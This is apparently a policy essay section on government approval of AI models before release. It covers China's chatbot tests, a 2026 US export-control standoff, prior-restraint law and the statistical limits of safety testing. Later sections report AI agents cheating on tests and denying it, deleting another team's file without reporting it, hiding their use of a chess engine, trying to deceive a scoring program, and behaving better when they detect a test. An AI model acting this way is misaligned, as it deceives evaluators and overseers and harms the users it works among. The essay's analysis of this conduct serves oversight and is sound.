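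Hall notes that if the head of an AI company could change its model at will, nobody would discover this by talking to the public version. Evaluators would have to examine the company instead. They could check whether an executive can order a change to the model's training without anyone else's approval, who can use versions without safeguards, and whether the company keeps records that its leaders can't delete. An evaluator working inside the company could do this more easily than one who received only a copy of the model.

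Evaluators can't check whether soldiers would disobey, judges would rule against a president, or a legislature would remove him. A country with strong courts might safely give its army a model that would be dangerous in a country without them. A model can also become more dangerous after approval if a new government dismisses the officials supervising its use.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose political power without a coup or any unlawful order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60% of US national income and can strike. Governments depend on citizens' taxes and on their work as soldiers and clerks. If AI did most of this work more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to act on what people wanted.

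Competition would push them in this direction even if nobody planned it. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals. Companies that gained from AI could spend some of their profits lobbying against limits on it. Citizens might still vote, but for politicians who relied on AI to write laws that few people could understand.

This theory is a problem for both sides of the argument over a broad test. Defenders of a narrow test want taxes and income support to deal with lost jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people lose influence over the state when they depend on its payments and it no longer depends on their taxes. Reviewers applying a broad test would have little reason to refuse any particular model, because people could lose control of their institutions even if every model did exactly what its users asked.

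The paper suggests measurements such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. A country could use these as warnings that people were losing influence, but none of them is a property of a single model, and none has an obvious danger level. More complex laws, for example, could mean that AI was taking over government or only that legislators had rewritten the tax code.

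The theory is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If people lost their incomes and political influence, unrest or a collapse in consumer spending might well interrupt the investment that progress requires. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. An annual public report on these measurements seems worthwhile and could accompany the yearly economic hearing suggested earlier, but its findings would be a poor reason to block a particular release.

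### What a reviewer could refuse

| Finding before release | What it could support | What testing can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| With all safeguards on, the model repeatedly encourages self-harm | Refusal until the developer fixes it | How many failures are acceptable |
| The model serves someone's interests in secret | Refusal | Little, if the evidence is clear |
| The model helps with plainly criminal orders, such as falsifying a vote count | Refusal, or a ban on sales to governments until the developer fixes it | Which disputed orders are legitimate |
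| One executive can secretly change the model | Approval only after the company adds controls | How widely to share control |
| Volunteers in a trial become lonelier | Usage limits and further measurement | How much loneliness is worth the benefits |
| The model is very persuasive, or less accurate when it persuades | Labels on campaign chatbots; limits on campaign use | Whether persuading people is a harm |
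| The model helps one political side more | Publication of the results | Where the center is |
| People are losing influence across society | New laws, not a decision on one model | How much influence people should keep |

All of these decisions involve some judgment, including those that could support a refusal. A reviewer has to decide whether a model may fail one self-harm test in a hundred or one in ten thousand, but almost everyone agrees that fewer failures are better, so only the limit is left to choose. People don't agree on which way a model's politics should move. A change that conservatives think makes it fairer may seem to liberals to make it more biased, so a reviewer who sets a passing score has taken a side. Persuasion falls in between, since many people who would object to a chatbot that talked voters out of supporting their party would welcome one that talked them out of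 a conspiracy theory.

The two kinds of test also need different rules on secrecy. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that regulators keep some test questions confidential so that developers can't train models to pass them. This makes sense for questions about self-harm, where the public agrees on what a good answer is. For political questions, secrecy would hide the reviewer's own bias. A legislature that required a political test would do better to publish the questions, even though developers will prepare for them.

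## Whether the power to approve would be used for political ends

An official who can keep a model off the market can ask for favors in return for approving it. Suppose a new model gives blunt answers about a scandal in the president's party, and each week of delay costs its developer $100 million in sales. If the reviewer says only that she still has concerns about political safety, the developer will probably guess that different answers would settle them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, makes this objection to White House review of models before release. It warns that concessions that serve the public at first can become a tool for restricting speech.

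Officials could refuse approval for political ends under a narrow test, but they would need a pretext involving weapons or hacking. A broad test would make political harm a lawful reason to refuse. China has used a broad test since 2023. The United States has no approval law, but its government still kept models from the public in the summer of 2026.

### China's tests for public chatbots

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require providers of services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government, according to Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026). In practice, that category includes nearly any chatbot open to the public. A company that uses a model only for research or internal work doesn't have to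 file, and one that builds an app on a model already on file can use a simpler local registration.

Filing sounds like paperwork, but a provider can't launch until the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts the filing. That makes it a pass gate.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in February 2024, in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values," such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, damaging the country's image or undermining national unity. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs, such as using algorithms to gain a monopoly, and seven are harms to individuals, such as invasion of privacy. The last two concern answers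 that are too inaccurate or unreliable for uses like medicine.

This is a fairly broad test. It covers social and political harm and a little economic harm, although it doesn't mention jobs.

Providers can run the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it, and officials then run their own checks. The 2024 document requires three sets of questions:

| Questions | Minimum number in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
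|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Without the set of questions that a model must answer, a developer could pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all. Some of those questions are about China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to talk about politics, and the general test checks that what it says is acceptable.

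The system hasn't stopped companies from releasing models. Baidu's Ernie Bot and several others opened to the public about two weeks after the rules took effect. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by late 2025. It publishes the services it accepts but not the ones it turns away, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. Review can still be slow and confusing. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers for advice, guessed at what to change, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

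The effect on content is easier to see. Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. Some of this would happen without the filing system, since China punished internet companies for forbidden content long before chatbots existed. But the tests push developers to train censorship into a model before anyone uses it. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so people abroad who download its models can get the censorship too.

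China publishes its risk list, sample sizes and pass marks in more detail than any of the American bills described earlier. Published criteria make it harder for officials to invent a new reason for refusing each company, but a government can still make political obedience one of the criteria.

### How Washington blocked two models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners." The government would help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order said that nothing in the section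 on the framework authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

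Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government said it feared hostile actors could get past Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a minor weakness. It said that recalling a model over such a weakness would, if applied to every company, essentially halt new releases. But it repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by law.

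The letter also stretched export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The firm accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a license for every foreign person. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

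On June 26, the department let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5." The president had disclaimed any licensing requirement less than a month earlier.

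Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and significant computing power for testing. Some of these promises extended existing arrangements, and all of them concerned security. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that officials asked it to change what Fable says about politics, but they could have made such a request in the same private talks.

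OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, at first only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that OpenAI limited the launch because officials asked it to, and that the company said this kind of access process shouldn't become "the long-term default." Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

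The administration finished the voluntary framework around August 1 and showed it to a group of companies three days later, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but left out open models, and that it didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art." Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that only the big companies had read the rules. A startup can't prepare for a review without knowing what it requires.

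More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text, the list of participants and the legal authority behind it (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

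### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the national security publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed basic facts the public still didn't know, such as which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

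Conner makes the fuller argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a license requirement, he writes, but the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. He imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic one. He also imagines it delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner has no evidence that either thing happened, but argues that nobody outside the government could find out if it did. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and thinks Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models.

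The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reaches a similar view even though it considers approval by an agency like the FDA deeply flawed. It thinks such an agency would at least give companies technical grounds for a decision and a chance to appeal. Cato calls the White House process "a licensing system in disguise" and expects companies that decline the voluntary tests to face retaliation. It wants Congress to replace the process with a law limited to significant risks.

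Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional while GPT-5.6 was still restricted. He thought the administration didn't know what would make a model safe enough, and he predicted that officials would refuse every broad release until they had a standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, because they cleared both Fable and GPT-5.6 before finishing the framework. It is still a bad sign that companies got approval before anyone had decided what approval required.

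Whether the administration singled out Anthropic is harder to judge. In February, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that this led some people to suspect the June order was also aimed at the company. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code, but the government did not restrict any of them.

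Some evidence points away from a political motive. OpenAI had a much better relationship with the White House, and it still had to wait 12 days to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, compared with the 19 days that Fable was off the market. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from OpenAI's delay that the policy did not apply only to Anthropic. A security official could also defend treating Fable differently from older models. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, so someone who found a better way past its safeguards could gain much more than they would from GPT-5.5. The administration may have acted for that reason, out of a grudge, or both. A published explanation would have let outsiders check the official reason against the evidence.

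### The free-speech objection

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it reaches the public. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security.

The US Supreme Court has allowed some licensing of speech under strict conditions. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected speech, decide within a short fixed period, and get a prompt ruling from a judge. A conditional approval law for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer instead. If courts treated a model's answers like films, they could strike down the law even if every reviewer were fair.

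It isn't clear that US courts would block an approval requirement for AI on free speech grounds. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges held that requiring a license to export encryption code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then loosened its export rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government could still have an interest in regulating what the code does.

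Courts have said less about chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still called it unclear in October whether weights are speech, but argued that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

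The government would probably have a good chance of defending a refusal based on what a model does, such as writing working attack software for anyone who asks. It would have a much worse chance of defending a refusal based on the model's essays favoring one party. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in *NRA v. Vullo*, that officials may not use their power over companies to coerce them into suppressing other people's views. That ruling should help a developer whose reviewer hints that changing the model's answers would speed up approval. But the developer would have to prove that the reviewer hinted this, and sue the agency that will decide on its next model.

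### What the government demands as a customer

The federal government already has a political test for the models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and not to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

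Buyers can usually choose what they want, and a developer that dislikes the terms can sell to everyone else. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. If a reviewer had to apply the same wording before every release, a developer that failed could not sell its model to anyone. The wording also shows how a neutrality rule can favor one side, since it names a dogma of the left and none of the right. A Democratic president could replace that example with climate denial and also call the rule neutral.

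The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the government can also punish a supplier for its terms of sale. A national security memorandum in June gave officials the added power to end contracts with technology suppliers whose repeated conduct is inconsistent with administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

### Whether safeguards would hold

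Supporters of approval reply that a good law would prevent most of this abuse. It would make the criteria public, treat equally capable models alike, give developers access to the courts, and rely on evaluators outside the government. They can add that the White House acquired its power over releases without any such law, so refusing to pass one doesn't keep officials out of release decisions.

Some secrecy would remain, because developers could prepare for hacking tests that were published. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests following the old rules on encryption, under which the government published the key lengths at which its controls applied but kept its methods of assessment classified. With a similar rule for AI, a developer could predict whether its model would face review. De Mooy would also set a maximum length for the review, after which the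 developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and stated their reasons. That seems better than automatic release or endless delay.

Equal treatment is fairly easy to check when the test is narrow. In June, Anthropic could answer the government by running the same request on eight other models. Anyone with access to those models could repeat the comparison, and a judge could ask the government to explain the difference. If the government had called Fable politically unsafe, Anthropic would have had no comparable reply. It could have shown that Fable scored better than GPT-5.5 on a bias test, but officials could have said they preferred different questions.

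Outside evaluators did not prevent the June order. The British government's AI institute, several private organizations and the US government itself had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before its launch. Commerce acted on Amazon's report because no law tied its decision to the evaluators' findings. Anthropic's framework would tie the decision to those findings. But evaluators give little protection if the test itself is biased. A Chinese provider, for example, may hire an outside firm to assess its chatbot, and the firm will check whether the answers comply with core socialist values.

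Court review would help most if judges could act quickly. The Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days, while a lawsuit can take years. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration and Anthropic were still in federal court in August over the Pentagon's February designation. Courts also tend to defer to officials on national security, so a company with a good claim of retaliation might still lose if officials had acted under a security law.

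These safeguards would make a narrow test reasonably, though not completely, safe from political abuse. They would work almost as well for the parts of a broad test where people agree on the right answer, such as whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt herself. They would work less well when an agency refuses approval because of predicted job losses. A judge could check that the agency had published its forecasting method and used it on every company, but would have trouble ruling that 60,000 lost jobs were acceptable and 80,000 were not. Conditions that apply to all developers, like reporting usage data, would leave less room for favoritism.

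The safeguards mostly fail when the test is for political slant. Evaluators could apply a published test honestly to every model, and judges could confirm this, even if the test favored the party that wrote it. In the United States, the best protection against such a test is the First Amendment, which might well lead courts to strike it down. A legislature would do better to leave political opinions out of the grounds for refusal and keep only narrower ones, such as secret loyalties or help with plainly criminal orders.

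Even a carefully limited law would do little if officials could restrict models under other laws instead. Suppose Congress required a narrow test with a 30-day limit and a right of appeal, and a model passed. The Commerce Department could still send its developer an export-control letter the next day. Conner therefore wants disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the government uses. Without such a rule, a developer would still need the president's goodwill after its model was approved under the new law.

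## Whether the tests and the evaluators are good enough

A reviewer with no political motive can still approve a model that proves harmful or refuse one that would have been safe. How often she makes either mistake depends on her tests and the people who run them. Tests are most advanced for catastrophic risks like cyberattacks and biological weapons. If tests can't support a decision about those risks, they are unlikely to support one about jobs or elections.

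### What makes drug approval work

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) worked out what the FDA's drug approval system needs in order to function. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has also written a history of the agency.

Carpenter and Ezell call a pass gate "approval regulation." Drug companies test carefully under it because they can't sell a drug without good results, and those results give the regulator grounds for its decision. Companies also want to keep the regulator's trust, because they make most of their money from their newest drugs and will soon need approval for another. AI developers are in much the same position.

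The system also depends on conditions that took most of a century to develop. The FDA knows which molecule it is judging and which company is responsible for it. It knows about trials because a company has to register a drug before testing it on people. Doctors know most of what can go wrong. For example, they can measure liver damage and have enough past cases to estimate how often a drug will cause it. Insurers and pharmacies make it hard to sell an unapproved drug in secret.

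### Where AI fits badly

Test results for one version of a frontier model may not apply to the next, because models change much more easily than drugs do. Customers can train a model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning, or connect it to software that lets it carry out long tasks alone. Either step can change what the model can do. A drug's molecule is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, so researchers can pool data from thousands of patients.

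It is hard to write a law that defines which variants of an AI model count as new products, as Carpenter explained in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a preliminary draft. If every variant counts, reviewers will have so many to check that they miss real dangers, but if few count, a dangerous one can escape review.

The second problem is that nobody knows the odds of the worst harms. Insurers estimate total losses from how often accidents happen and how much each one costs. Suppose one expert thinks a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, and another thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion one. The first expects $10,000 of damage and the second expects $1 billion. If the model would bring $100 million in benefits, a reviewer comparing benefits with catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act would approve it on the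 first estimate and refuse it on the second.

Safety tests may miss harms that nobody thought to include. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but Carpenter and Ezell note that the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teams have the same weakness, because they test for dangers somebody has already imagined.

AI risks can also spread, unlike most drug risks. A bad drug harms the people who take it, while a pathogen designed with a model's help could kill people in countries that had refused to approve the model. A drug that fails its trials stays off the market, but someone could steal a model that failed its tests and use it.

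Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI, but they think the biggest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Enforcement looks somewhat easier than they feared, because a handful of companies still build most frontier models. Researchers have developed many more tests since 2024, but still have no agreed way to turn the results into a probability of catastrophe.

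### Ways to adapt approval to AI

Carpenter suggests that evaluators first develop standard tests for a fixed set of models, then adapt those tests to new variants. Evaluators could then spend most of their time on what had changed. To catch developers who avoid registration, regulators could look for the huge amounts of computing power and electricity that training a frontier model requires. Rival developers might also notice and report the evasion.

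For harms whose probability is unknown, Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology." Experts would describe in detail how a model might, for example, take over a power grid, and what damage would result, before anyone tried to calculate a probability. Military planners do something similar in war games. Pharmacology also began with descriptions of poisoning and added statistics later. He warns that a frightening story should not automatically lead to the strictest rule, since people would respond to the danger too.

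He would also consider starting with a registration or reporting law and using it to learn what a stricter law needs. For example, if officials discovered three unregistered models, they could treat three as the minimum number of violations and adjust their enforcement. The laws in California, New York and Illinois could serve this purpose if officials study the reports they receive.

### How much a clean result proves

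Suppose evaluators try 1,000 times to get a model to help with an attack, and it refuses every time. The model could still have a small failure rate that those attempts missed by chance.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually use the 95% upper bound, which is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ and e⁻³ is about 0.05.

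| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the trials alone can't show that. A few thousand failures in a million uses might be acceptable if each one produced a rude answer, but not if each one gave a terrorist usable help with a pathogen.

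Even these figures assume that the trials are independent. If the evaluators took 50 attacks and reworded each one 20 times, they would have 1,000 results but might have learned little more than they would from 50 independent trials. The bound would then be closer to 6% than to 0.3%.

The evaluators also have to notice every failure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that researchers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges to detect cheating by AI agents, and both can be unreliable. If the judges missed half of the failures, the bound after 1,000 apparently clean trials would double to 0.6%. Efroni plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This works well for the planted loopholes but can't guarantee that the agent hasn't found another one.

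Most importantly, the trials have to resemble real use. Evaluators who send a model a thousand polite requests learn little about how it would respond to a determined attacker, however carefully they calculate the bound on its failure rate.

A reviewer needs much less evidence to refuse a model than to approve one. If one untrained tester gets usable help toward a biological weapon, as in the example of the company two weeks from launch, the reviewer knows without thousands more trials that the model can give such help. She still has to judge whether the company's monitoring would prevent an attack.

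### What current tests can tell apart

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In one task, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

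*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating is relevant to catastrophic risk because Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

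A reviewer could use these results to treat Gemini 3.8 Flash differently from GPT-6.2 Astra, but would have more trouble with models close to a pass mark. Opus 5.5 would pass a 5% limit, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so passing would not show that its true rate is within the limit.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. Gray Swan averages its results over 25 scenarios, so a model could score 0.8% overall by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. If that scenario involved switching off a safety monitor, the reviewer would want to see its result separately.

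Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against biological misuse show why even a low failure rate can matter. A single attempt had a 2.9% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, so an attacker who made 24 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The developer might stop the attacker sooner by closing suspicious accounts, but the attacker could also learn from each failure. An attacker who got past the safeguards might still fail to obtain a working weapon.

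Results from other tests of cheating sometimes differ from Gray Swan's. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). By contrast, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four developers on tasks with tempting shortcuts, and measured exploit rates as low as 0%. These results can all be correct, because models cheat more on some tasks than on others.

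Evaluators also have to decide what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that a chess game would measure its ability, and left a chess program where the model could use it. Astra used the program in all 20 games without disclosing this. When Hoang added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games. With only five games, the true rate of use could plausibly still be as high as about 45%, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance. A reviewer who had seen only the first version might have refused the model over an ambiguous instruction, although the ambiguity does less to excuse Astra's failure to disclose that it used the program.

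Cheating can also distort tests of dangerous abilities. Before the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the program that scored their cybersecurity test, according to Faisal. If the agents had faked a high score and done nothing else, a reviewer might have overestimated their hacking ability. NIST says evaluators increasingly need to consider loopholes in their tasks.

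Recent models also more often show signs of detecting when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, more of the same tests won't help, because none of them will resemble real use. Evaluators could make tests look more like ordinary work, or compare the results with how the model behaves after release, though that comparison would come too late to prevent a false approval.

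### Changes after approval

In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites research in which a few harmful training examples were enough to get past a model's safeguards. It says removing the safeguards could cost as little as $200. People can do this without restriction if the model's weights are published. A developer that keeps the weights private can screen customers' fine-tuning data or refuse to offer fine-tuning.

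New tools can matter as much as new training. CFG notes that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that adding tools and supporting software to a model could give it dangerous abilities. Suppose evaluators ran 1,000 clean trials on a model that could only answer questions, and the developer then let it operate a computer. If they ran 100 clean trials on the new version, its bound would be 3%, not 0.3%. They could give the earlier results some weight only if they had good reason to think the new tool hadn't affected the behavior they were testing.

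If a model kept learning from its users, this problem would be constant. The reviewer would have to approve the method of updating the model as well as the model itself, and keep testing samples after approval.

The FDA's experience suggests that a reviewer shouldn't rely too heavily on tests that developers promise to run later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. Once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry, which is another argument for approvals that expire.

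### Who would do the testing

CAISI, the most likely American reviewer, has a budget of about $15 million a year. Sexton considers this too little to assess models systematically, and wants at least $100 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so CAISI could afford at most about 15 a year even if it did nothing else. Gray Swan's tracker lists five new models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI dated between November 10 and November 18. Some are close relatives that could share a review, but a reviewer with a 30-day deadline would have had to assess all five at the same time.

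In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, described the center as "tiny" and said it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), said the center's officials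 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A center in this condition could run useful tests, but a developer would have good reason to object to giving it a veto.

In 2023, the British government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That was several times CAISI's current annual budget, although the money was meant to last more than one year.

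Carpenter and Ezell compare AI oversight with banking, where US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. That was about a dozen for each of the country's nearly 5,000 insured banks. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so a few hundred good evaluators might be enough, if the government could compete with AI companies to hire them.

Skill matters because a weak evaluator can miss problems that a model really has. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break through models' safeguards. In one set of results on its site, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants succeeded at least once. Many of the others may not have tried very hard, but a reviewer who hired one of them would have learned little about the models.

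Private companies could supply some of the missing expertise. In October, the AI company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and its first benchmark from a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). But Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. This conflict of interest is a small problem for a published test that anyone can examine, but it would be a much larger one if Scale decided whether Meta's models pass.

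Gray Swan also has ties to developers. It pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan publishes its results but keeps the test questions private, so outsiders can't fully check whether they are fair. A government reviewer could inspect the questions in confidence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund independent evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. Accreditation would help a reviewer avoid incompetent evaluators, which the common fund described earlier would not do by itself. But neither accreditation nor funding would quickly increase the number of experts.

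### Whether a veto would produce better tests

Supporters can reply that approval laws don't have to wait for good tests, because the laws create demand for them. If a developer can't sell a model worth billions of dollars without convincing evidence of safety, it will pay people to find out how to produce that evidence. Universities would train more evaluators once there were jobs for them.

It would also pay for most of the testing. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval regulation is the experiments, not the agency's decision. Drug companies run their own trials, and since 1992 they have also paid fees that help the FDA hire reviewers. A similar fee on frontier developers could raise the $85 million a year that CAISI lacks, although it would make the agency partly dependent on the industry it reviews.

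The history of the FDA gives this reply some support. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but not block them before they were sold. Congress added a safety review before sale in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people. Even then, a drug could normally go on sale if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for approval before selling them.

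Frances Kelsey's work at the FDA shows that a reviewer can make the right decision before anyone has a test for the harm in question. In 1960 she received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly asked its maker for more evidence, partly because of reports of nerve damage, which kept the drug off the US market. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, which the company's tests had not been designed to find. But the same caution would also have delayed a safe drug, and that delay would have been forgotten.

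Drug testing and regulation improved together, so it's hard to tell how much one caused the other. Much of the science came from outside the FDA. Cancer researchers, for example, helped develop the practice of testing drugs in phases, and the FDA drew on their work. A veto over AI would give developers a strong reason to look for better tests, but they might not find any.

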